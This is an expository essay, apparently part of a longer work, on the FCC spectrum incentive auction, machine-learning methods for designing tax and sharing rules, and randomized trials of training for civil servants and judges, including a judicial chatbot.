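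Some of the choices were political. Congress had told the FCC to preserve the population that each station served, but no station can move without some risk of new interference. After public deliberation, the FCC decided that a station could lose at most 0.5 per cent of that population, having also considered a limit of 2 per cent. Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that the looser limit would have cut the average number of constraints on a Philadelphia station from 63 to 49, and that the FCC would have paid less for stations there. The commissioners were weighing some viewers' reception against public money, and a better solver could not have determined the right balance.

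### The results

The FCC first tried to clear 126 MHz of spectrum, or 21 television channels. After each round of buying, it ran an ordinary auction in which phone companies bid for the spectrum the stations would give up. If the bids did not cover the cost, the FCC lowered the target and started another stage.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations asked for | Phone companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
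| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) reports winning bids of $19.8 billion, or $19.3 billion after discounts for small and rural companies. The FCC paid $10.05 billion to the owners of 175 stations, of which 30 moved to a lower band and the rest went off the air. It set aside up to $1.75 billion for moving costs, and at least $7.3 billion went to reduce the federal deficit. Another 957 stations had to change channels, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction*. The FCC finished moving them in 2020.

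Many observers blamed weak demand from phone companies for the fall in the target from 126 to 84 MHz. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly said that this was not a "failed auction" but that the agency needed a significant review of how its rules and design had affected the results (Reuters, 2017).

### Owners of several stations

The proof covers an owner with one station and one thing to sell. It leaves out owners choosing between going off the air and moving to a lower band, and companies that owned several stations.

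Suppose one company owns both A and C. If C leaves at $30 million, A's price freezes at $30 million. If the company instead withdraws C at the start, the two channels are full once B leaves at $50 million, and A's price freezes there. C stays on the air in either case, but the FCC pays the company $20 million more for A.

Milgrom and Segal also proved that no group of separate owners can all gain by departing from honest bidding. That holds here because leaving early does nothing for C, so a separate owner of C has no reason to do it to help A. The FCC also forbade stations to communicate during the auction. But someone who owns both stations can withdraw C early to help A without another owner's cooperation.

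Withholding can pay even when the company gives up a sale. Let *P* be the clock price at which the stations would normally freeze and *P′* the higher price that withholding produces. A company that holds back station 3 to sell station 1 for more comes out ahead if

(*P′* − *P*) φ₁ > *P* φ₃ − *v*₃

where *v*₃ is the value of the station it keeps. The left side is the extra money from station 1, and the right side is the lost profit on station 3.

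Doraszelski and colleagues simulated this for the whole country, using estimates of each station's value. In one simulated outcome for Philadelphia, at the 126 MHz target, the investment firm NRJ held back a small station. It lost a profit of $40.6 million on that station but earned $51.8 million more on another, which froze at a clock price of 225 instead of 129, so NRJ gained about $11 million overall. The FCC bought the same number of stations in the area as it would have otherwise, but paid $539 million more for them because the prices of other owners' stations rose too.

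Nationally, withholding raised the simulated payments by 42.4 per cent at the 126 MHz target and by 13.5 per cent at 84 MHz. Owners withheld few stations, about 29 on average at the 84 MHz target. The FCC would have bought largely the same stations without withholding, so most of the increase was a transfer from taxpayers to station owners.

These percentages are uncertain. At 84 MHz, the simulation predicts total payments of $2.8 billion, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Part of the gap exists because the simulation assumes that every eligible station took part. When it includes only the stations that did, the predicted payments rise to $4.8 billion and the effect of withholding falls to 9.8 per cent. The true effect could well be larger, because the simulation leaves out most of what a company could gain by withholding a station in one city to raise prices in a nearby one.

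The evidence from actual behaviour is also mixed. Three investment firms, including NRJ, bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015, sold only 19 in the auction and got rid of another 26 soon afterwards, at a loss overall. Doraszelski and colleagues consider this consistent with withholding. But in their own simulation the three firms sell about 19 stations whether or not anyone withholds, so the number sold is little evidence either way. Most joint ownership was also much older than the auction, so these firms were only a small part of the issue.

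Milgrom and Segal defended their priorities by arguing that the crucial challenge was to attract small sellers. The simulations provide some support for this argument. Replacing full participation with the actual turnout raised predicted payments by nearly 70 per cent, far more than withholding did at the same target. An auction that guarded better against large owners but deterred small ones might have cost the public more.

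### What the commissioners needed to understand

If understanding is relative to a question, the FCC understood its auction well enough to promise every remaining station a channel. The promise held however the solver searched, because the software lowered a station's price only after finding a channel plan that included it. But it required accurate interference data, which came from a physical simulation of the stations' signals. No later check would have caught a mistake in that data, so it mattered that engineers outside the FCC could examine it.

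The commissioners could also rely on tests to show how fast the solver, SATFC, was. The proof about bidding is short enough for a lawyer to follow, and reading it would have led them to the assumption that mattered most, which is that no company owns more than one station. They could have asked what happens when a company owns two without knowing how SATFC works.

The FCC had reason to ask about investors who were buying stations. The press was reporting on them by 2012, and a member of Congress asked the FCC about speculation in February 2014. The investors were responding to the coming auction, as one would expect from the Lucas critique. The FCC welcomed them because it thought they would be more willing to sell than a religious or college station, for example. Its limits on joint ownership were meant to protect competition for advertising, and they exempted many of the stations that investors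 bought. Milgrom and Segal write that market power became a larger problem after the design was substantially complete.

The New York simulations assumed, as the proof does, that every station had a separate owner who bid honestly. More simulations of the same kind could not have shown what would happen if that assumption was false. Doraszelski and colleagues did test this, but they needed 23,710 days of processor time for the 84 MHz target alone, and the first public version of their paper appeared when the auction was already under way.

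As a partial remedy, the designers had considered using bids from areas with more competition to cap prices in areas with little, but they decided this was too complex. Doraszelski and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, under which a company that withholds a station must also withhold any others it owns that have a larger broadcast volume. This would prevent it from holding back a minor station to sell a major one for more. In their simulations, the rule removed 71 to 89 per cent of the extra cost, depending on the target. The FCC had already published the broadcast volumes and would not have had to change the solver, though it might have faced legal obstacles. The estimate also assumes that ownership would have stayed the same, but investors who knew of the rule in advance might have bought different stations.

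## Tax schedules designed by machine learning

Economists wrote the rules of the spectrum auction, and the software only worked out which stations could fit. Other researchers have used software to find the policy itself, usually a tax or a rule for sharing money. So far this work has been limited to simulations and experimental games, but it raises the question of what a finance ministry would need to know before adopting a tax schedule that a computer had found.

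### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), from the software company Salesforce. It simulated a small economy of four or ten workers, which are programs that move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. The programs are rewarded for coins and penalized for effort. They were not programmed to specialize, but the less skilled learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

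Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate in each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax year, and each worker receives an equal share of the revenue. The workers and the planner use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that raise its score. As the workers adapt to the tax rates, the planner learns to adjust the rates in response.

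This arrangement is unstable. Workers who face heavy taxes before they know how to earn may learn to do nothing, and a planner that starts too early learns the wrong lessons from workers who are still unskilled. The researchers therefore let the workers practise without taxes, then exposed them to almost random ones, and only then let the planner search for good rates.

The planner's objective was either the total number of coins multiplied by a measure of equality, or the workers' average well-being, with more weight on those with low incomes.

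As a benchmark, they used a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra dollar at income *z*:

T′(*z*) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + *a* × *e*)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than *z*, where a dollar for the average person counts as 1. The number *a* compares how many people earn about *z* with how many earn more. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0.2 and *a* is 1.5, the best rate is 38 per cent when *e* is 0.87, but only 15 per cent when *e* is 3.

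In the simulation, a standard statistical estimate of the elasticity, based on the workers' incomes and taxes, was 0.87, but the formula produced the best results when the researchers assumed about 3. A key reason is that the formula treats each worker's response as independent. When the top builder's tax rose in the simulation, it bought less wood and stone. This lowered prices, and with them the incomes of gatherers who earned far too little to be in the top builder's tax bracket.

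In a simpler economy that met the assumptions of the Saez formula, the planner found almost the same tax rates as the formula. In the trading economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by more than 8 per cent on weighted well-being and by more than 12 per cent on equality times output. With ten workers, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. The researchers gave the formula an advantage by using the elasticity that suited it best, which a real ministry would not know.

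With four workers, the planner set the highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest rates just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues wrote that it was "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the schedules. The schedules changed with the map and with which workers lived near the wood, but repeated runs in the same setting produced similar ones, so they did not arise by chance in training.

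High-earning workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose a schedule taxes the first 40 coins at zero, the next 120 at 60 per cent and anything above 160 at 10 per cent. A worker that earns 160 coins a year for two years pays 72 coins each year, or 144 in total. If it earns 300 coins in one year and 20 in the next, it pays 86 coins in the first year and nothing in the second. Workers did not do this under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings bring no saving. The planner's schedule lost some revenue to avoidance but still raised the most.

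### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to win votes from real people. Four players receive coins in every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins, and the others each receive 10 or fewer.

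The researchers chose three rules from political philosophy for comparison. If the richest player gives all 10 coins and each of the others gives 2 of their 4, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6.

| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian | Number of coins given | 16 | 3.2 |
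| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins given | 10.24 | 5.12 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares tempt everyone to give nothing and benefit from what the others give. The libertarian rule encourages giving but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player gave less when the others were poorer.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and estimated how these imitations would vote. The program then looked for the rule that would win the most of their votes. Next, 2,508 new people played under the program's rule and one of its rivals, and voted on which to use in a final round played for more money. The program's rule won 66.2 per cent of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, though this last advantage disappeared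 when inequality was greatest. It also won 62.4 per cent against people who had trained for about an hour to divide the fund and were paid for each vote they won.

Roughly, the rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they give, but returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. It is this simple partly because the researchers deliberately gave the program no memory, so it could not base a payment on earlier rounds. The full rule is a surface that turns two numbers, the fractions given by the richest player and by the others, into shares of the fund. A player could use the one-sentence version to decide how to behave, but she would need the surface to check a particular payment.

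### Language models as citizens

More recent projects have used language models to simulate the public. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one small language model to run 100 workers, whose incomes and personal details are based on US census data. One worker might be a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose their hours, and a planner run by the same model adjusts the rates in the seven US tax brackets.

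The planner's schedule scored 93 per cent higher than the US federal rates of 2024. But when Karten and colleagues tested small changes to that schedule, inspired by Saez's method, they found a schedule that scored 114 per cent higher than the federal rates. Saez's method also scored higher than the planner in a version with three brackets. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the planner improved on Saez's solutions, so an official who read only the abstract would get the ranking wrong. *TaxAgent* (2025), which also used a language model as planner, reported better results than Saez's method.

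The 93 per cent is also hard to interpret. A worker's well-being fell whenever the language model rated the worker's character as dissatisfied with the taxes, and a mismatch of one bracket was enough to halve it. Much of the gain may therefore have come from satisfying characters whose opinions the researchers supplied.

### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the simulated workers adapt as the taxes change. That is true inside the simulation, but the researchers decided what the workers wanted and could do. A ministry would have to find out whether its own taxpayers are similar.

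To test the effect of assuming self-interest, Koster and colleagues trained a second program on simulated players who cared only about maximizing their own return. When players started with unequal amounts, the program's rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who formed a majority. But real people in the richest player's position soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on imitations of human players. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well. The researchers needed real players to find out when assuming self-interest would lead to a worse rule.

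Imitation has a weakness too, because it copies how people behaved under old rules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both projects, describes this as a paradox, because finding a good rule requires a good model of people, but building that model requires seeing how people behave under the rule. One solution is to try a rule, collect new data and repeat. In the investment game, this took about seven rounds to produce a rule that beat strong rivals, but it would be impractical for a government to change its income tax that many times to gather data.

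A simulated population can also look realistic and still respond wrongly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the problem in its title. The workers in the LLM Economist had a realistic spread of incomes, but that does not prove they would respond correctly to a new tax, just as a good forecasting record was not proof for the eight-dollar model of bank lending.

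A more informative test is whether simulated people respond correctly to a reform that has already happened. *S²-MAS* (2026) applied learned decision rules to 1,060 real urban households in China under the tax reform of October 2018, which raised the basic monthly deduction from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. The researchers fixed the rules before scoring them but had not established that these households were absent from the data used to develop the model. A ministry would want to rule out this overlap, because a model can appear to predict outcomes that were already in its development data.

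Language models may also depend heavily on what economists already know. Li, Liu and colleagues adapted one to predict which flexible workers in China would enrol in a pension scheme (*Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, 2026). Its predictions improved mostly because the researchers gave it the pension rules and estimates from a conventional statistical model, and filtered errors out of its training material.

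Real taxpayers can hide income, emigrate or set up a company, which the simulated workers in the AI Economist could not do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax schedules depends on taxpayers not responding in ways the model leaves out. A ministry could search for some of these responses in advance. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a program that generates plans for incorporating a business and identifies loopholes that would let people avoid a lot of tax.

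### Who chose the objective

Equality times output sounds like an even-handed compromise. The preprint of the AI Economist study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), defines equality among N workers as

1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

where the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Multiplying this by the total number of coins has a consequence that is easy to miss. In an economy of four workers, an extra coin adds 2 points to the score if the poorest worker gets it, 1.33 if the second poorest does, 0.67 for the third and nothing for the richest, as long as their order stays the same.

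If the workers have 10, 20, 30 and 60 coins, the score is 66.7. If a fire then destroyed 20 of the richest worker's coins and nobody gained anything, the score would still be 66.7. Some voters would accept that and others would object, but a minister who approves the objective should know that she is making this judgement. The score also doesn't measure how hard anyone works.

The choice of objective can matter more than the details of the tax. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) searches for carbon taxes in a simulated economy with several generations alive at once. The first tax it found raised overall welfare by the equivalent of a 1.6 per cent increase in consumption, but some of the earliest generations lost up to 5 per cent. Requiring that no generation lose reduced the gain to 0.42 per cent.

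Koster and colleagues let players vote partly so that researchers would not have to choose the objective. They acknowledged that a majority can use its votes against a minority. This happened in a three-worker version of the LLM Economist, where two workers kept electing each other as planner and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. Using a language model as the planner does not make the choice of objective neutral either, since earlier research summarized in *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these models have implicit political preferences.

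### How much a simpler rule gives up

The carbon tax that harmed no generation depended only on the total carbon emitted so far. Kübler and colleagues then let the tax also depend on the amount of carbon that production emits and how close the climate is to a tipping point. The welfare gain rose only from 0.42 to 0.45 per cent, so a ministry could reasonably choose the simpler tax. But the more complex tax was still a simple formula with three inputs, so the comparison is little evidence of what a neural network could achieve.

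*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers trained a program to hand out a shared resource that lasted only if players gave enough back. The program learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to give less, for a time, to players who returned too little. After studying what it did, the researchers wrote an explainable rule that performed about as well and was more popular with the players.

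The AI Economist gives less support to simple tax schedules. Its planner's gains over Saez's formula ranged from 2 per cent to more than 12 per cent, and Zheng and colleagues thought their results pointed to a trade-off between simplicity and welfare. But they compared the planner with existing kinds of schedule and left measuring the trade-off to later research. A simplified version of the planner's own schedule might keep much of the gain.

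### Tested results or a stated reason

Suppose a ministry finds a tax schedule that nobody can explain. In a three-year trial in randomly chosen towns, it raises the incomes of the poorest tenth of households by 5 per cent without reducing revenue. Rejecting it for lack of an explanation would cost poor families money. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, though they didn't know how. The schedule would also be easier to understand than an opaque lending program, because anyone could look up the rates and work out what they owed. Many existing tax rates are the result of old political bargains, and it would be odd to require a better explanation for rates designed by a computer.

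The argument depends on the trial, and none of these projects has run one with a real tax. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), did not endorse using its policies in practice either. A trial could also mislead, because people may respond differently to a three-year experiment than to a permanent tax, as Lucas's firms did with the temporary credit. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will help train the final rule may try to influence it.

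As with a bank's credit model, knowing why a tax schedule works would help the ministry judge when it might stop working. If officials learned that high taxes on middle incomes work because few people in that range can choose their hours, they would know to reconsider the rates once freelance work became common.

Parliament may also want to change the schedule before passing it. The planner set all seven rates together, so if legislators cut one to win votes, the other six may no longer be right. An official who understood why the rates fitted together could suggest how to adjust the schedule. Otherwise she would have to rerun the program with the new rate fixed and ask parliament to accept whatever rates it produced.

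A worker who earns 100 coins will want to know why she pays a higher rate on her next coin than someone who earns 300, and a good score in a simulation is a poor justification to give taxpayers. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist's original plan as taxing every income level at marginal rates above 50 per cent, and lower incomes at up to 80 per cent. They doubt that it would be politically acceptable.

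Officials can invent a plausible reason for almost any schedule, and a wrong explanation could be worse than none. They can test a proposed reason by writing a simple rule based on it and comparing its results with those of the original schedule, much as the DeepMind researchers did in their shared-resource game. Any difference is the loss from using a rule that officials can explain. That loss was close to zero in the game, and if it were large for a real tax, parliament could decide whether to accept it.

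## Trials of training for officials and judges

An official deciding whether to adopt a tax schedule that a computer found would have to judge whether the trial that tested it made a fair comparison and whether the result would hold in other towns. Universities and civil service academies teach these skills, but few researchers have tested whether the courses change what officials and judges decide.

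### An econometrics course for new officials in Pakistan

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reported a randomized trial with participants it called deputy ministers. The label is misleading, because they were recruits to Pakistan's civil service, not politicians. They were about 27 years old on average and had passed an exam that selects roughly 200 of 15,000 candidates a year. Even a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, described them as well into their careers.

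Econometrics is the use of statistics to answer economic questions, and this course focused on telling causes from coincidences. Suppose former pupils of schools that gave out deworming pills earn more than other people. The pills may have helped, or richer towns may have been more likely to give them out. A trial that chooses the schools at random rules out the second explanation.

In October 2020, each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to these methods by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, and a self-help book that served as a placebo. A lottery then decided which book each official received. The chance of getting the econometrics book was 60 per cent for officials who had chosen it and 15 per cent for those who had chosen the self-help book. The researchers accounted for these choices in their comparisons, so a prior liking for statistics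 does not by itself explain the results.

Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarizing the book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021, each group met online to hear the best essayists, watch a half-hour lecture by its book's author and discuss it. The work counted towards graduation from the recruits' training academy, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

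| Outcome | Effect of the econometrics course |
|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative analysis, rated from 1 to 5 | 0.9 points higher before the lecture, 1.5 points higher after it |
| Would run a randomized trial before launching a programme | 17 percentage points more likely before the lecture, 22 after it |
| Score in the academy's public policy course | 0.5 standard deviations higher |
| Score in its research methods course | 0.8 standard deviations higher |
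| Score in its teamwork course | No effect |
| Public money they would spend on evidence from a trial | 300 per cent more |
| Public money they would spend on a correlation | 33 per cent less |

The exam results are the most reliable. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the class to ahead of 69 per cent of it, and a gain of 0.8 to ahead of 79 per cent. The academy set these exams as part of its normal programme, so the officials were not trying to please the researchers. But the research methods course covered some of the same material as the book, which gave the econometrics group an advantage.

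The largest effect on how much officials valued quantitative evidence was 1.32 standard deviations. The paper's abstract describes the corresponding 50 per cent rise as an effect after six months, but the officials gave these ratings at the end of the March workshop, shortly after hearing Angrist lecture. Just before the lecture, four months after the books were assigned, the effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which is still large.

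The 300 per cent is an increase in what officials said they would spend, and none of them commissioned a trial. When asked about their own money, they said they would spend $6 to $13 more, about 1 per cent of a month's salary. The 50 per cent fall in what they would spend on correlations also refers to their own money, although the abstract describes it as public money.

### Whether the officials changed their minds

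In May 2021, the researchers asked the officials to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs in Kuchlak, a town in Balochistan. Officials of similar rank were facing the same choice at the time. To avoid hinting at the answer they hoped for, the researchers recommended the computer labs.

Both groups expected deworming to raise children's later incomes by about 5 per cent. The researchers then showed them a short summary of a trial that had found a 13 per cent rise in hourly earnings up to 20 years later. Officials who had studied econometrics moved their estimates towards 13 per cent, and the share of them choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The increase came only from officials who had expected less than 13 per cent, as it should have. In the self-help group, most people kept their estimates, and a few moved theirs away from 13 per cent.

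This was still a choice in a questionnaire. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), a set of conference slides from January 2023, adds evidence from the officials' work a year after the course. The trained officials were twice as likely as the others to recommend funding for deworming and recommended three times as much money. They were no more likely to recommend policies on which they had received no trial evidence.

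These recommendations are the best evidence in the study that training changed real decisions. But the researchers registered their hypotheses about them only in December 2022, after Mehmood (2022) had announced the result in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, an abstract for a conference that June. The registration therefore came too late to show that the researchers did not pick their hypotheses to fit the data.

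It is also unclear whether the trained officials weighed the evidence well. The summary they read said that children who received deworming got up to three more years of schooling, but in the original study, by Joan Hamory and colleagues, the two to three extra years were years of deworming. The officials could hardly have noticed this mistake from the summary, so despite their new respect for trials, they depended as much as before on whoever described the trials to them. Deworming is also disputed as a policy. A 2019 Cochrane review, which pooled the results of many trials, found little sign that treating all the children in an area improved their growth or school performance. An official who doubles her support for a policy because of one trial has come to value trials, but may still not check what the others found.

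### The tax officers' experiment

Chen, Mehmood and Naseer designed a follow-up experiment to test part of this. Its registry entry, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2022), describes the same kind of course and placebo for tax officers, with two differences.

Everyone in the first experiment received the same trial summary, so it could not show whether training helps people tell strong evidence from weak. In the new experiment, half of the officers received a page about a randomized trial in which reminder letters increased tax collection, and the other half received a page about a study that had found only a correlation between the letters and tax collection. If the course taught officers to tell the difference, it should have a larger effect on those who read about the trial.

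The researchers also planned to measure how many reminders the officers sent and how much tax they collected. An increase in revenue would have been stronger evidence of the course's value than questionnaire answers.

The researchers planned for 300 officers, and 230 took part, half in each group. In January 2023, they had the data but had not finished analysing it. A CV, Mehmood (2024), mentions the extension to front-line officials without giving results, and Mehmood's website lists no published version of the study. This experiment would be the most informative about judgement, but its results have apparently not been reported.

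### Measuring confidence and test scores

Most evaluations of training do not measure its effect on decisions. The Evaluation Academy, a British government programme, teaches civil servants how to find out whether policies work, partly so that they can teach their colleagues. A 2025 trial of the programme measured its effects on participants' confidence, professional networks and knowledge.

Outcomes such as networks and confidence are easier to measure than decisions, which may take years and seldom come in comparable form. Networks may matter more than they seem to, because an official who knows whom to ask can draw on understanding she lacks. Confidence is harder to interpret, because a more confident official might challenge a consultant's faulty analysis or approve it without asking anyone.

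The brief *Strengthening Judicial Independence* (Kayani and Shah, 2026) reports a trial from December 2025 in which about 180 Pakistani judges attended four hours of online training in economic reasoning. The researchers chose half of them at random to take a multiple-choice test of "judicial rationality" before the training, and the rest took it afterwards. The training had a statistically significant effect in "at least one of the estimated models". Five independent tests of a course with no effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The brief nevertheless recommends making economics a standard part of judges' training, though it acknowledges that a more controlled setting would make the study more valid.

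### Basic economics and difficult antitrust cases

The record of real decisions is longer for US judges. Antitrust law, which restrains monopolies and agreements not to compete, often requires them to assess rival economists' evidence. When an American Bar Association task force surveyed 42 antitrust economists, only 24 per cent thought judges usually understood the economic issues.

In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They recorded whether each was appealed and whether the judge had previously taken a basic course at the Law and Economics Center, now part of George Mason University. They treated an appeal as a sign of a possible mistake, because appealing costs money and the parties have usually hired economists who can spot errors in the judge's economics.

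Baye and Wright classed a case as complex if the decision contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression", "game theory" or "economic expert". This gave 222 complex cases and 492 simple ones. The appeal rate was about 10 per cent higher for complex cases. In simple cases, parties appealed significantly less often against trained judges than against untrained ones. In complex cases, they found no evidence that training made a difference.

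One might expect this from a basic course. Suppose two supermarket chains want to merge. A judge who has taken the course will see why losing a rival could let the merged chain raise its prices. The course will help her much less if one economist predicts a rise of 1 per cent and another predicts 6 per cent because they used different towns for comparison.

Judges chose whether to attend, which weakens the design because those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Baye and Wright controlled for the judges' antitrust experience, further education and the party of the president who appointed them, but could not measure how careful the judges were. Another weakness is that appeals also depend on how much money is at stake and on whether the losing side expects the higher court to agree with the judge.

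A subtler problem is that the measure of complexity came from the judge's own words. Of two equally difficult mergers, one could count as complex because a trained judge discussed the "economic analysis", and the other as simple because an untrained judge ignored the economists. The untrained judges' simple cases would then include more of the difficult cases, and would be appealed more often even if the course had taught nobody anything. The finding about complex cases is also uncertain, because 222 decisions may be too few to detect a small effect.

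Wright was at George Mason, which offered the courses. In an earlier abstract, for *Is Antitrust Too Complicated*, Baye and Wright (2009) observed that the boom in economic evidence had been good for economists and for "schools offering basic economic training to judges".

Even so, this is the most direct evidence here on whether simple training carries over to harder problems, and it is discouraging. The Pakistan trial provides little evidence on this question, because choosing a policy after reading about a randomized trial is the task its book prepares people for. Suppose one of those officials had to decide whether to approve a lending program that had reduced defaults in 50 randomly chosen branches. She would know why the random choice mattered, but might not think to ask whether the developer had retrained the program since, or whether borrowers would learn to game it once every branch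 used it. Understanding trials could even make her too confident in the results of this one.

### The Manne programme

Henry Manne, a legal scholar who wanted judges to think more like economists, created the courses that Baye and Wright studied. His centre began teaching them in 1976. By 1990, about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, including two Supreme Court justices and 67 appeals court judges. Critics called the courses junkets that indoctrinated judges in free-market economics, and opposition led to a bill that would have effectively banned privately funded training for federal judges.

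In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu tested whether the programme changed the judges' work. They linked attendance records to the published opinions of federal appeals courts and to about a million criminal sentences in the lower courts. They compared judges' decisions before and after the two-week course, using judges who had not attended as a benchmark. Courts assign most cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should have faced similar cases to their colleagues.

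After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They ruled more conservatively in economic cases, decided against regulatory agencies more often and favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. They also imposed longer prison sentences. Mehmood and colleagues, who include the same Daniel Chen, cite this work as evidence that economics training explains up to 30 per cent of the recent shift towards economic conservatism among American judges.

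The sentencing result is the most surprising. A plausible explanation is that economists often assume people weigh the likely punishment before committing a crime, so harsher punishment deters them. A judge who accepted this might see more value in a long sentence. In that case the lesson carried over to a new subject, but the effect was not clearly desirable. How much an extra year in prison deters people is a factual question that a general economics course does not settle.

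The main weakness is again that judges volunteered for the course. Judges who were already becoming more conservative might have been more likely to sign up, so the change attributed to the course might have happened anyway. The study also cannot show whether the new rulings were better or worse, since nobody knows the correct decision in each case.

The two studies of these courses may both be right. The courses could have taught judges to avoid elementary mistakes, which reduced appeals in simple cases, and also made them less sympathetic to regulators. Baye and Wright controlled for the president who appointed each judge, but this would not remove any influence the course itself had on the judge's politics.

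### How the choice of teacher shapes policy

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The Manne programme suggests that training could contribute to capture without bribes or threats, if officials learn to see problems as the industry does. This is a particular danger with AI, because many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that build them. Fellowships that supply legislators with technical staff raise the same concern.

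Another experiment in Pakistan shows how much a course's content can matter. *AI Education as State Capacity* describes workshops that taught randomly chosen senior officials about AI. The officials became more willing to adopt AI and allocated more money to digitization. The researchers also exposed some officials, again at random, to activism about fairness in AI, which reduced both their willingness to adopt it and the money they allocated. A government could therefore raise or lower its digital budget by choosing who teaches the course.

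According to Mehmood's summary of the experiment, the AI workshops also improved how officials resolved disputes on an online platform and how citizens rated their efforts, while the fairness activism made both worse. The higher ratings may not mean that the enthusiasts were better teachers, because citizens may not notice if a system treats some groups unfairly.

Not all training is simply indoctrination. The econometrics course made its students more favourable to randomized trials, which was no doubt its aim. But it did not make them less likely to visit an orphanage or volunteer in a poor school, although earlier research had suggested that studying economics can make people less generous. Nor did it reduce their respect for qualitative evidence or senior officials' advice.

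Inviting teachers with different views may not be enough, since Manne's lecturers included both Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who favoured a larger role for government. An academy could also test students on cases where applying the lesson leads to the wrong answer. For example, students taught that markets usually work well should be able to recognize a market that doesn't.

### Teaching judges to use AI

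The study closest to the subject of machine-designed systems is Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*. The researchers helped to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani judgments and laws. They randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups:

- 1,197 received the chatbot and six 90-minute lectures on how to use it;
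- 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 received only the general course.

Judges who had the specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than those without access. Access with the general course led to only 10 extra logins and 25 extra prompts. The specific training also led judges to use the chatbot more to improve their writing and less for open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is harder to detect. This is evidence that a course can influence when people rely on a machine as well as how much.

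Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. This evidence is weaker because the lottery assigned judges rather than districts and the records cover only one year after the training. Data on reversals by higher courts will not be available for years.

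The training raised judges' support for using AI in their work by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The same researchers developed the chatbot, helped design the course and measured the results, so the trial also raises the question of who should do the teaching.

None of these trials dealt with governing machine-designed systems. JudgeGPT is built on an opaque model, but the judges were only learning to use it. Other people had already decided to introduce it, chosen its documents and written its instructions. Checking every citation would not tell a judge whether a new version was safe to install. An experiment with chess grandmasters came closer to testing whether people can learn what a machine has discovered, but it did not involve regulation.

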